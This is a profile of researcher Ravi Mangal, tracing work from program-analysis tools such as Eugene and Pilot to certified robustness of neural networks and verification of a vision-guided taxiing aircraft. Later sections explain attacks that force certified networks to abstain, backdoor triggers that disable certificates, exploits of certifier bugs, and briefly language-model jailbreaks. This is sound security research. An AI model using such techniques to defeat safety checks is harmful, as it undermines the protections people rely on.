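# Ravi Mangal: from program analysis to assured machine learning

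## Career and doctoral work in program analysis

Ravi Mangal is a computer scientist who studies how to show that systems containing neural networks are safe. His work belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs as mathematical objects and uses logic to check whether they do what they should. His *Research Statement* describes neural networks as brittle, because slight changes in their surroundings can sharply degrade their performance, and as opaque, because their structure and parameters reveal little about how they reason. They also lack specifications. An engineer can state exactly what a sorting routine must do, but a network learns its task from examples, and nobody has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph.

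Mangal received a B.Tech. in information technology from Veermata Jijabai Technological Institute in Mumbai in 2010, then an M.S. (2012) and a Ph.D. (December 2020) from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Alessandro Orso supervised the doctorate, and the dissertation was part of a turn towards neural networks. From January 2021 to June 2024, Mangal was a postdoctoral researcher with Corina Păsăreanu at CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute. Mangal joined Colorado State University in August 2024, and the university's *Current Computer Science Faculty and Staff* lists Mangal as an assistant professor. Mangal's curriculum vitae records research internships at Google (2014) and Microsoft Research (2016), distinguished paper awards at the conferences PLDI (2014) and ESEC/FSE (2015), and a best paper nomination at ESOP (2014). Mangal is one of five investigators on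 a grant of about $3.7 million from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, for work from 2025 to 2027 on attacks against language models that handle code.

Both awards were for papers on ordinary software. Between 2014 and 2016 Mangal published eight conference papers with Mayur Naik, then at Georgia Tech, most of them also with Xin Zhang, a fellow member of the group. The papers deal with a practical weakness of program analysis tools, which raise too many false alarms.

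### Program analysis in four lines of code

Program analysis is automatic reasoning about how a program can behave, often without running it. Take this program:

```
x = a whole number typed by the user
if x < 0:  y = -1
else:      y = 1
z = 10 / y
```

A formal specification is a mathematically precise statement of what a program must do. Here it could be "y is never 0 at the last line", since division by zero would crash the program. Testing can try a few values of x, but a user might type any of infinitely many, so an analysis has to cover them all at once.

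Abstract interpretation does this by computing with simplified descriptions of the values instead of the values themselves. Suppose the analysis describes each variable by an interval. Then y lies in [-1, -1] after the first branch and in [1, 1] after the second. Where the branches meet, the analysis needs one interval that covers both, and the smallest is [-1, 1]. That interval contains 0, so the analysis warns of a division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because y is never 0. An analysis that instead records the possible signs of y gets {negative, positive}, which leaves out zero, so it proves the program safe. Mangal's later work uses the same technique, both on networks and on explanations of them.

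An analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Both analyses above are sound, though the interval version is imprecise. An unsound analysis might check only the second branch. Its result would be correct here by luck, but it would still report that the program is safe if someone changed the -1 to 0.

No algorithm can give exact answers for all programs, so every tool approximates somewhere. Sound tools raise false alarms, and on real software they raise many. Georgia Technology Research Institute's *Petablox* (2020), the final report of a project that Naik led, notes that when the Clang Static Analyzer, a widely used bug finder, was run on the encryption library OpenSSL, the vast majority of its warnings were false. Program analysis tools had also overlooked Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug discovered in 2014. The bug was traced to a single line of code and exposed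 as many as two-thirds of the world's web servers.

### Letting a user correct an analysis

In 2015 Mangal, Zhang and colleagues, in *A User-Guided Approach to Program Analysis*, proposed Eugene, a system that lets a developer mark individual reports as right or wrong and then reruns the analysis with those verdicts as extra input. The person who writes an analysis knows its approximations but has never seen the programs it will be run on, so Eugene relies on the developer, who knows the program and can often see at once that a warning is false but cannot repair the analysis.

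Their running example is a detector of data races. A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. The detector consists of rules in Datalog, a logic programming language in which a program is a set of facts and if-then rules. Simplified, there are three:

1. If two lines may run in parallel, then the line that follows the first may also run in parallel with the second.
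2. If line p may run in parallel with line q, then q may run in parallel with p.
3. If two lines may run in parallel, may touch the same memory and share no lock, report a race.

On the Apache FTP server, a program of about 130,000 lines with its libraries, these rules produce five reports about one small class. One report is correct, because a thread can read a field at line 9 while another thread clears it at line 18. The other four are false alarms about a block of clean-up code at lines 17 to 24. The program checks a flag under a lock before that block, so only the first thread can enter it. Rule 1 steps from line to line and ignores the flag, so the detector reports that two threads can be inside the block together. A developer who knows the code can quickly see the mistake, but to avoid it by analysis alone, the detector would have to track the flag across all threads, which is too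 slow for programs of this size.

Eugene splits the rules into hard ones, which the result must obey, and soft ones, which it may break with a penalty. Rule 1 is a natural candidate for a soft rule because it introduces the approximation. Eugene then replaces the variables in each rule with line numbers, which turns the analysis into a long list of true-or-false constraints called clauses. Finding the best answer is then the known problem of weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), which is to choose true or false for every fact so that all hard clauses hold and the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses is as large as possible.

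A cut-down version with invented weights shows the effect. Call the real race A (lines 9 and 18) and two of the false ones B (lines 17 and 18) and C (lines 19 and 20). The soft clauses are:

- A holds, because a reader and the clean-up code may run in parallel (weight 5).
- B holds, because two threads may enter the clean-up code (weight 5).
- If B holds then C holds, because lines 19 and 20 come after lines 17 and 18 (weight 5).
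- Each report is absent (weight 1 per report). This keeps the solver from asserting races without a reason.

Now the user rejects B, which adds a clause "B is absent" with weight 8.

| Reports in the result | Total before the verdict | Total after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15 | 15 |
| A and B | 11 | 11 |
| A and C | 11 | 19 |
| A only | 12 | 20 |

Before the user's verdict, the best result contains all three reports. Afterwards, the best result breaks the clause that led to B. Without B, nothing supports C, so the small preference for absent reports removes C too, even though the user never looked at it. A survives because it has a separate derivation, and every combination without A scores lower. Eugene behaves the same way on the real server, where rejecting one report removes all four false ones and leaves the true one.

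Mangal and colleagues made the user's verdict a soft clause because users can be wrong. If its weight were 2 instead of 8, dropping B and C would score 14 and keeping everything would score 15, so the solver would keep everything despite the verdict. Eugene learns the weights from training programs for which it has the desired output. A rule's initial weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the times it holds in that output to the times it fails. The learner then repeatedly runs the analysis, raising the weight of any rule that the result breaks too often and lowering the weight of any rule that it breaks too seldom.

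Mangal and colleagues evaluated Eugene in two ways. In the first, they ran it with two analyses on seven Java programs of roughly 130,000 to 200,000 lines each, including libraries. One analysis detected data races, and the other identified method calls that can lead to only one piece of code. They simulated user feedback on a random 5 to 20 per cent of the reports, taking the labels from a slower, more precise version of the same analysis. In the second, nine graduate students used Eugene with an analysis that tracks how information flows through a program. Each student labelled eight reports for each of two programs, drawn from a set of three benchmarks of 600 to 4,200 lines.

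| Analysis | Feedback | False reports removed | True reports kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data races | 5% of reports | 66% | 97% |
| Data races | 20% of reports | 89% | 98% |
| Single-target calls | 5% of reports | 29% | 92% |
| Single-target calls | 20% of reports | 57% | 99% |
| Information flow, benchmark 1 | 8 reports from a student | 78% | 62.5% |
| Information flow, benchmark 2 | 8 reports from a student | 79% | 100% |
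| Information flow, benchmark 3 | 8 reports from a student | 46% | 82% |

A small amount of feedback can remove many false reports when they share a cause. The race detector produced 4,421 reports on luindex, a document-indexing tool, and labelling about 2 per cent of them removed 62 per cent of the false ones. Eugene did less well on the smaller programs, and Mangal and colleagues suspect this is because false reports with separate causes give it little to generalise from. The students took between 5.5 and 11.5 minutes on average to inspect the reports for a benchmark. A rerun could take much longer, up to two hours on the largest program.

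The figures for the seven large programs deserve some caution because a report counts as "true" if the more precise analysis also produced it, which is weaker evidence than a person confirming the bug. Eugene's weights were also learned from the output of that kind of analysis. The experiment therefore measures how well Eugene imitates a computationally heavy analysis using a lighter one and some hints. That is useful, but it is a less direct measure of how many real bugs a developer would find.

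### What feedback cannot guarantee

The paper calls Eugene's results sound in the sense that they satisfy every hard rule. This is weaker than soundness as defined above. The original race detector was sound because it applied rule 1 everywhere, but Eugene removes reports by making exceptions to rule 1. After feedback, the absence of a report no longer proves the absence of a race.

On luindex, with labels on about 2 per cent of the reports, Eugene kept 89 per cent of the 2,597 true reports and lost nearly 300. All the students' labels were correct, yet on the first benchmark Eugene dropped more than a third of the true reports on average. One student had included only one true report among the eight, and Eugene discarded most of the other true reports. With another student's selection, it kept them all. The invented example shows how true reports are lost. Rejecting B would have deleted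 C even if C had been a real race, because B and C share a derivation and the solver has no other information about C. Explicitly approving C would have saved it, but only if the user had got as far as looking at it.

Mangal and colleagues also say that Eugene tolerates some wrong labels as long as most are right. The user study cannot test that claim because no student made a mistake. Labels could not suppress some false alarms on the third benchmark, where users would have had to write new analysis rules.

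In later work from Naik's group, *User-Guided Program Reasoning using Bayesian Inference*, Raghothaman, Kulkarni and colleagues compute a confidence value for each alarm from a probabilistic model of the analysis rules, and update the values as the user inspects alarms. They rank the alarms by confidence, so a mistaken inference only moves a real bug down the list, where a patient user can still find it.

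### Searching for a cheap abstraction

Some false alarms can be removed without human help by describing the program more finely, as with the signs and intervals above. But finer descriptions take more time and memory, and a large program has an enormous number of places to refine. Zhang, Mangal and colleagues (2014) automated the choice among them in *On Abstraction Refinement for Program Analyses in Datalog*, which Zhang led.

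In their example, two procedures, f and g, each create an object and pass it through the same two helper functions, which return whatever they receive. An analysis that examines each helper only once mixes up the two objects and cannot show that g's result differs from f's object. Examining a separate copy of a helper for each call keeps the objects apart, but copying everything makes a program grow exponentially. Each of the two helpers can be copied or not for each of the two callers, and these four choices give 16 possible abstractions.

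The search first tries the abstraction that makes no copies, which fails. It then examines how the analysis reached the unwanted conclusion and extracts the smallest sets of decisions sufficient to cause it. Any abstraction that contains one of those sets must fail in the same way, so the search discards it without running the analysis. A MaxSAT solver picks the remaining abstraction with the fewest copies. Its hard clauses record the derivations seen so far. Its soft clauses give weight 1 to each copy avoided and weight 5 to each question settled, so settling a question always outweighs avoiding all four possible copies. In the example, the third run, which copies both helpers for f and neither for g, proves the claim about g.

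The search can also show that a proof is impossible. A second question is whether f's own result differs from the object that f created. They are the same object, so no abstraction can prove that they differ. The method combines steps from the first and third runs to show that the untried abstractions would fail too, so it stops after three runs instead of 16.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight Java programs with two analyses, one of which tracks the objects that each variable may refer to. For that analysis, the search settled every question, either by finding a proof or by showing that no available abstraction could give one. A standard version with a fixed, uniform level of detail settled at most half of the questions on any program. The final abstraction was never more than 5 per cent of the maximum size. The longest single run on the largest program took about seven minutes,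 compared with more than six hours for the standard version. The search chooses only among sound analyses, so it does not put soundness at risk as Eugene does. A poor choice wastes time or leaves a false alarm in place. Zhang's group, now at Peking University, is still working on the subject. *On Abstraction Refinement for Bayesian Program Analysis* (Shi, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) extends refinement to analyses that reason with probabilities.

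### Solvers for very large problems

Both methods use a MaxSAT solver for their hardest step, and the problems they produce are far too large to write out in full. A rule about two lines of code stands for one clause per pair of lines, and the number of clauses grows even faster for rules with more variables. In *Volt* (2015), Mangal, Zhang and colleagues put the full count for five Java programs at between 10³⁵ and 10⁴⁰ clauses.

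Nearly all of those clauses hold trivially, so Volt writes out clauses only as needed. It solves a small initial set, adds any omitted clauses that the solution violates, and solves again. Once the solution satisfies every omitted clause, it is also the best solution to the full problem. For one program of 119,000 lines, this reduced some 10³⁶ clauses to about ten million.

Ten million was still hard for solvers to handle. Mangal and colleagues tried six of the leading ones at the time. Four finished on the three smaller programs, in roughly two to four hours, and none finished on the other two.

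A user who wants to know whether one report is genuine does not need a truth value for every fact in the program. Zhang, Mangal and colleagues used this observation in *Query-Guided Maximum Satisfiability* to build a solver called Pilot. Pilot first solves only the clauses that mention the facts in question. It then checks, without solving the rest of the problem, that the rest could not change the answer. To do this, it takes the clauses at the border of the solved region that the current answer violates, removes the unexplored facts from them, which makes them harder to satisfy, and solves again with these stricter clauses included. If the best total does not rise, nothing beyond the border can improve the answer, and Pilot stops. If it rises, Pilot adds the clauses responsible to the region and repeats the procedure.

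Zhang and colleagues compared Pilot with a conventional solver on 19 problems of up to 22 million clauses, 16 of which came from analyses with user feedback of the kind Eugene handles. Pilot solved all 19, in 107 seconds on average, while the conventional solver ran out of time or memory on eight. Pilot was often slower on the easier problems because it calls the underlying solver several times, where the conventional approach calls it once. For the race reports on the FTP server, Pilot took 53 seconds and the conventional solver took 5.

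## Certifying robustness and checking networks in use

Eugene and related tools had an obvious specification to check, since a program should have no data races. Neural networks have no such specification, so *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, a short 2019 position paper by Mangal, Nori and Orso, proposed checking partial properties instead. Mangal spent much of the next four years on one of these properties, robustness.

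Interest in robustness came from adversarial examples, inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. In a well-known case, faint noise changed an image classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

### Two definitions of robustness

Local robustness is the property that no change to an input within a set distance changes the network's answer. Write F(x) for the answer of network F on input x, and ε for the distance. Then F is locally robust at x if

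> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, called a norm. For images, it may be the largest change to any pixel value or the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, called this definition both too strong and too weak. It is too strong when there is no attacker, because a single failure at some x′ that would almost never occur violates it. It is too weak because it covers only the inputs that somebody has picked, and there is no principled way to pick them. Requiring local robustness at every possible input would close that gap, but no useful classifier could meet that requirement, because its output has to change somewhere and inputs on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together.

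Their alternative, later named probabilistic Lipschitzness, assumes that inputs come from a probability distribution D. It looks at the network's numerical scores f(x) for the classes and not just at the winning class. For two inputs x and x′ drawn at random from D, it requires that

> Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − p.

With k = 2, r = 0.1 and p = 0.01, this means that at least 99 per cent of input pairs within 0.1 of each other have scores no more than twice as far apart as the inputs.

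Local robustness holds against an attacker because it allows no exceptions within distance ε of a starting input, but it doesn't cover other starting inputs. Probabilistic Lipschitzness covers the whole input distribution but tolerates rare exceptions, which an attacker would look for. Mangal and colleagues intended it for settings without an attacker. It also limits only how much the network's scores can change, so a small permitted change can still flip the answer when two classes are nearly tied.

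The 2019 paper included an algorithm but no implementation. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020), built a component called PROLIP. It relies on a generative model, a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs such as images of handwritten digits. PROLIP works in three steps:

1. It takes a box-shaped region of the random numbers and uses abstract interpretation to compute a box that contains every image the generative model can produce from them.
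2. It computes an upper bound on how fast the classifier's scores can change anywhere in that second box.
3. It computes a lower bound on the probability of the original region. If the bound from step 2 is at most k, that probability counts towards the required 1 − p.

A complete proof would need a search that keeps choosing regions until the total is high enough. Mangal and colleagues implemented PROLIP and measured its running time, but only sketched the search. Any proof would apply to the inputs the generative model produces, which may differ from those the classifier receives in use.

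Mangal's dissertation, *Reasoning About Programs in Statistically Modeled First-Order Environments* (2020), combined this work with a second use of statistics, for ordinary programs. An analysis may fail to find a proof only because it lacks an assumption, such as a limit on the size of an input. Mangal's "observational abstract interpreters" infer likely assumptions from observed runs and prove the program correct under them. They then insert each assumption into the program as a run-time check, which detects violations of the assumption while the program is in use.

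### Checking each input as it arrives

Run-time checks became the centre of Mangal's argument about networks at Carnegie Mellon. In July 2022 Mangal gave a talk at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, on why safe machine learning needs them. The abstract appears in the seminar report, Bardin, Jha and Ganesh's *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, and the argument runs as follows:

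1. Protection against adversarial examples requires local robustness at every input that the network may meet in use.
2. Nobody knows the distribution of those inputs before deployment, or even which inputs are possible.
3. Nobody can therefore verify the requirement in advance.
4. Each input is known once it arrives, so the system can test local robustness at that input.
5. If the test fails, the network should abstain, which means declining to give a prediction and handing the case to a fallback.

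The 2020 work relied on the assumption that a learned model of the distribution would be good enough. The run-time check needs no such model, but when it abstains, a person usually has to take over.

A certifier is a procedure that performs the test by trying to prove local robustness at a given input. A sound certifier never approves an input where the network is not locally robust. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) states the resulting guarantee as a theorem with a short proof. Suppose an attacker has moved an original input by at most ε, and the certifier approves the altered version. The network then gives the same answer for every input within ε of the altered version, including the original, so the attacker has not changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because a network that misclassifies the original will give the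 same wrong answer for the approved version.

Run-time use also requires speed. An exact test of local robustness is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Mangal and colleagues cite tools that took up to five minutes per image on a small network and still finished on at most 80 per cent of images. A much faster test uses a Lipschitz constant L, here an upper limit on how quickly the lead of one class over another can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads every rival by more than ε × L, no permitted change to the input can put a rival ahead. With ε = 0.5 and L = 4, the lead must exceed 2, so a lead of 3 passes and a lead of 1.5 fails. The network may still be locally robust at an input that fails, but this test cannot prove it.

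### Repairing an unsafe output

For some requirements, the system can correct the output instead of abstaining. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021), which Leino led and Mangal co-wrote, adds a final layer to an existing network to enforce safe-ordering constraints. These rules require the scores of the classes to come in a permitted order whenever the input meets some condition.

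Suppose a network advises a pilot to turn left, turn right or fly straight. One constraint might be that "straight" must not rank first when another aircraft is close ahead. If the scores in that case are 5 for straight, 4 for left and 1 for right, the layer finds a permitted order, perhaps with left first. Leino and colleagues proved that the outputs are always safe and that the layer preserves the original network's accuracy whenever the constraints allow. The amount of computation the layer needs depends on the constraints and the number of classes but not on the size of the network, and the layer added less than a millisecond even on large networks.

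The layer cannot repair a failed robustness check, because a safe-ordering constraint concerns a single input and its scores, whereas local robustness compares an input's answer with the answers for all its neighbours. An image close to the border between "cat" and "dog" has neighbours on both sides, so either answer disagrees with some of them. In the Dagstuhl talk, Mangal left the repair of such failures to future research, so the system still has to abstain when the check fails.

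### Forcing a network to abstain

An attacker can exploit abstention by making the check fail without changing the network's answer. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), another paper Mangal co-authored, describes such attacks.

Suppose, for example, that a network takes a single number as input and answers "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, and that the radius ε is 1. An input at 1.5 passes the check, because everything from 0.5 to 2.5 is positive. An attacker moves it by 0.9, to 0.6. The network would still answer "positive", which is correct, but the check now covers the range from −0.4 to 1.6. That range crosses 0, so the network abstains.

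The same attack works on any input whose distance from the boundary is between 1 and 2. If the distance is more than 2, a permitted move always leaves the input more than 1 from the boundary. An input is therefore safe from degradation only if it is locally robust at twice the radius that the check uses, even when the certifier is exact.

In experiments against leading certified defences, Leino and colleagues forced networks to reject inputs that the networks would otherwise have classified correctly. Mangal calls the loss of usefulness drastic in his *Research Statement*. If rejected inputs go to a person, an attacker could also overwhelm that person with cases.

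*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), a separate work, describes related attacks that require tampering with a network's training, whereas a degradation attack only alters inputs. The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger pattern. In a network that reads handwritten digits, adding the trigger to test images lowered the share with certified robustness by up to 85 percentage points, while the network performed normally on clean images.

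### Why a cascade of certified models can fail

Using several networks can also reduce abstentions. A cascade tries them in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every certifier in it is sound.

Suppose again that inputs are numbers and the radius is 1. Model A, which goes first, answers "dog" above −0.5 and "cat" below. Model B answers "cat" for everything below 3.

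- At input 0, A gets no certificate, because its boundary is only 0.5 away. B does get one, so the cascade returns "cat" and certifies it.
- At input 0.8, A's boundary is 1.3 away. A gets a certificate, so the cascade returns "dog".

The two inputs are only 0.8 apart, so the certificate at 0 was false. Each model's certificate is valid for that model, but a small change to the input can switch the cascade from one model to the other. Running several certifiers on a single network avoids this problem, since they all certify the same function. Mangal presented such a scheme, which combines fast and exact certifiers, at the 2022 workshop FoMLAS.

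Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack and tried it on cascades that Wong and colleagues published in 2018 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table gives five of the 15 comparisons, as percentages of the test images.

| Images and permitted change | Best single model: correct and certified | Cascade: correct and certified | Cascade: correct under attack |
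|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5 | 96.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.2 | 65.4 | 7.7 |
| MNIST, straight-line distance 1.58 | 44.0 | 74.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.7 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 36/255 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 57.2 |

On MNIST, the attack succeeded on up to 89 per cent of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. On CIFAR-10, the figure ranged from 3 to 18 per cent.

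Mangal and colleagues also say that a cascade is almost always less robust under attack than the best single model is certified to be. This holds in seven of their eight comparisons on MNIST but in none of the seven on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results do not show that those cascades are better than single models either, because a stronger attack might lower the cascades' figures further. The proof does not depend on these results.

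They propose a vote among the models as a sound alternative. An attacker within the permitted distance can change only the answers of models without a certificate, so the result is safe if the certified votes for the winner outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. In their thought experiment, three models are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 images, and two of the three succeed on each of 75 images. The vote is then correct and certified on those 75. They found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data, because the models need to differ and still overlap enough.

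### The case for certification

By 2023 certified defences had made progress in research, but few practitioners used them. Mangal and colleagues wrote *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* to answer the doubts this raised. The $\ell_p$ norms in the title include both distances described above.

Critics say that small, norm-bounded changes are a poor model of real attacks. An attacker trying to fool a camera can rotate an object or put a sticker on it, but often cannot adjust every pixel. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that the same mathematics can cover some larger changes, for instance by limiting the angle of a rotation. They also argue that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool that network too.

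Mangal and colleagues also argue that larger models and more data will not solve the problem, because adversarial examples are not the sort of input that natural data contains and they persist in the largest models. In response to doubts about whether one component's robustness matters to a whole system, they cite early evidence that it can strengthen safety proofs for vision-guided machines.

The paper's main theorem is that an attacker limited to distance ε cannot push a network's accuracy below its verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network is both correct and certified. On those inputs, the certificate guarantees that the attacker's change cannot alter the network's answer, and the change is assumed not to alter the true label, so the answer stays correct. If a network is right on 80 of every 100 inputs and both right and certified on 70, its accuracy under attack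 is at least 70 per cent. Testing against known attacks cannot guarantee such a minimum, since a better attack may appear later.

The theorem relies on separability, the assumption that any two inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. Without this assumption, robustness can force errors. If ε is 1 and a cat is at 0 and a dog at 1.5, an attacker can move both to 0.75, where any label the network outputs is wrong for one of them. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard image collections are separable at the usual distances, and conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in principle.

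In practice, developers estimate verified robust accuracy on a test set. With 10,000 randomly drawn images, a standard inequality puts the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. That holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, which, according to the Dagstuhl argument, nobody knows. The run-time guarantee does not depend on this assumption.

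Mangal and colleagues concede that certification is useful mainly with certified training, which shapes a network from the start so that a fast certifier works well on it. They cite a result by Leino that for separable data there is always a function that is accurate, robust and exactly certifiable with a Lipschitz constant. Training may not find this function, and approximating it may take a larger network than robustness alone would need. The usual method of bounding the Lipschitz constant multiplies the bounds for all the layers, so any slack grows with depth. Standard attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, has no Lipschitz bound.

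### Flaws in the certifier's code

The theorems assume a sound certifier, and a program that implements one can have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code of a Lipschitz-based certifier that Leino, Zifan Wang and Fredrikson had published in 2021. All three also co-wrote the 2023 position paper, though Mangal was not an author of the certifier. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws:

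- **A wrong Lipschitz constant.** They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely affects its true sensitivity. The code then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 per cent at distance 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images that it had certified.
- **Ties.** The code certified any output in which all classes had equal scores, at any distance. An attacker who knows the network can search for an input that produces such a tie.
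- **Rounding.** For networks with very small weights, rounding errors gave a Lipschitz constant of 0, which implies that the scores never change.

The design also had a problem, because its method for estimating the constant approaches the true value from below and so can underestimate a network's sensitivity. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches from above, and proved their program correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

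On normally trained networks, the old and new programs nearly agree. For one digit classifier, they certified 95.76 and 95.74 per cent of the test images respectively. The old program's figures for such networks were therefore about right, but an attacker who supplies the network or the input could make its certificates meaningless, and certificates are meant to protect against attackers. The new program handles only a simple type of network, and its one-off calculation took hours for a CIFAR-10 model.

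Rounding also affects other certifiers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), attacks that exploit it succeeded against more than half of the random linear classifiers tested and in 15 per cent of cases on a digit-reading network. The certificates should have ruled out these attacks. Mangal and colleagues had argued that certification can end the contest between attackers and defenders. These results suggest that part of the contest moves to the certifier's code, where program verification can help.

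Certified accuracy has risen, though for very small changes to an image. The best CIFAR-10 figure that Tobler and colleagues cite is 78.1 per cent at a straight-line distance of 0.141, or 36/255, which still leaves more than a fifth of the images without a correct and certified answer. The best single model in the cascade experiments reached 51.7 per cent at that distance. The distance is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each.

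### Remarks on wider AI risk

In their 2023 position paper, Mangal and colleagues briefly discuss systems other than image classifiers. They write that as AI systems grow more powerful, people could deliberately use them to cause widespread damage. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions on making biological weapons, but automated methods can find text that defeats the refusals, an attack known as a jailbreak. The certificates described here do not cover jailbreaks, because adding a string of gibberish to a request is not a small change as measured by a norm.

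In the *Research Statement*, Mangal notes that organisations have been willing to deploy models with known weaknesses while better training methods are slow to arrive. As a stopgap, Mangal again proposes a run-time check, which would use a language model's input, output and internal state to decide whether the model should abstain. Apart from the remark on misuse, neither document takes a position on catastrophic risk, AI timelines or regulation.

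## Proving the safety of machines that see with neural networks

A locally robust network can still be wrong, so certifying its robustness does not show that the machine using it is safe. In the *Research Statement*, Mangal argues that safe behaviour is hard to specify for a network alone but easier for the whole system. For example, an engineer can require an aircraft to stay within 8 metres of a taxiway's centre line. The network inside the system remains opaque, so Mangal wants safety arguments that combine formal proof with empirical evidence about how the network performs. Specifying safety for the whole system helps less where safety is hard to define, and Mangal names healthcare and judicial decisions as examples.

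### Specifying the network instead

Other researchers want better ways to write specifications for networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) criticises VNN-LIB, the standard format for stating what a network should do. Local robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but stating it for a single image of a digit takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format also has no formally defined meaning and can refer to only one network at a time. Two newer languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, remove many of these problems. Vehicle can also connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system, which is close to Mangal's aim.

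An engineer still has to know what specification to write. This is feasible for a collision-avoidance network that receives five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion. One of its specifications forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Specifications are harder to write for networks that process camera images, and Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition.

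Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, derive the specification from the network itself. They record which neurons are on or off for most training images of a class, then try to prove that the network assigns every input with that pattern to that class. On handwritten digits, a proven pattern covered up to 84 per cent of the test images, while small neighbourhoods around the training images covered none. Stricter patterns match fewer images of other digits but miss more of the correct digit. The loosest pattern for 0 matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and 20 other digits, while a stricter one matched 775 zeros and one other digit.

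Such a proof shows that the network is consistent with what it has learned, but what it has learned may be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches the proven pattern for 1, and they treat it as a flaw in the data. Someone has to look at the image to decide whether the label or the pattern is wrong.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

The main test of the system-level approach is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed it in a study that Păsăreanu led. The system works in a loop:

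1. A camera photographs the taxiway.
2. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line.
3. A controller uses the estimates to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right.
4. The aircraft moves, which changes the next photograph.

This is a closed-loop system, meaning that its actions change what it senses next. TaxiNet, its perception network, turns sensor data into an estimate of the system's state. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

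Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into five bands and the angle into three. The controller and the aircraft's motion then become short lists of rules. No such rules exist for the camera, the weather and the network, so a table of probabilities replaces all three. It comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images, which gave these figures for the heading:

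| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The table would be no larger if the network had a billion parameters. TaxiNet chose the correct band for 70.0 per cent of headings and 62.4 per cent of positions. The counts from Păsăreanu and colleagues include eight cases in which it mistook one side of the taxiway for the other, although they write that it never does this.

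PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then works through every possible sequence of readings and moves and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a violation. The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published figures. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight should go straight, and 61 per cent of the time it does. It has a 27 per cent chance of turning right, mostly because TaxiNet has read the heading as left. It is then to the right of the line and pointing right, with a 3.7 per cent chance of turning right again and exceeding 35 degrees. Multiplying 0.27 by 0.037 gives a 1 per cent chance of breaking the heading limit within two steps. PRISM does this calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

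The probabilities are estimated from a sample, so they may be inaccurate. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the image counts into confidence intervals for the system's chance of failure, at levels from 95 to 99 per cent. This is far slower, and FACT could not get past four steps in two hours, even after they had removed every kind of misreading that never occurred in the sample. Some of those misreadings may still be possible, but leaving them out made very little difference in the one smaller case they could check.

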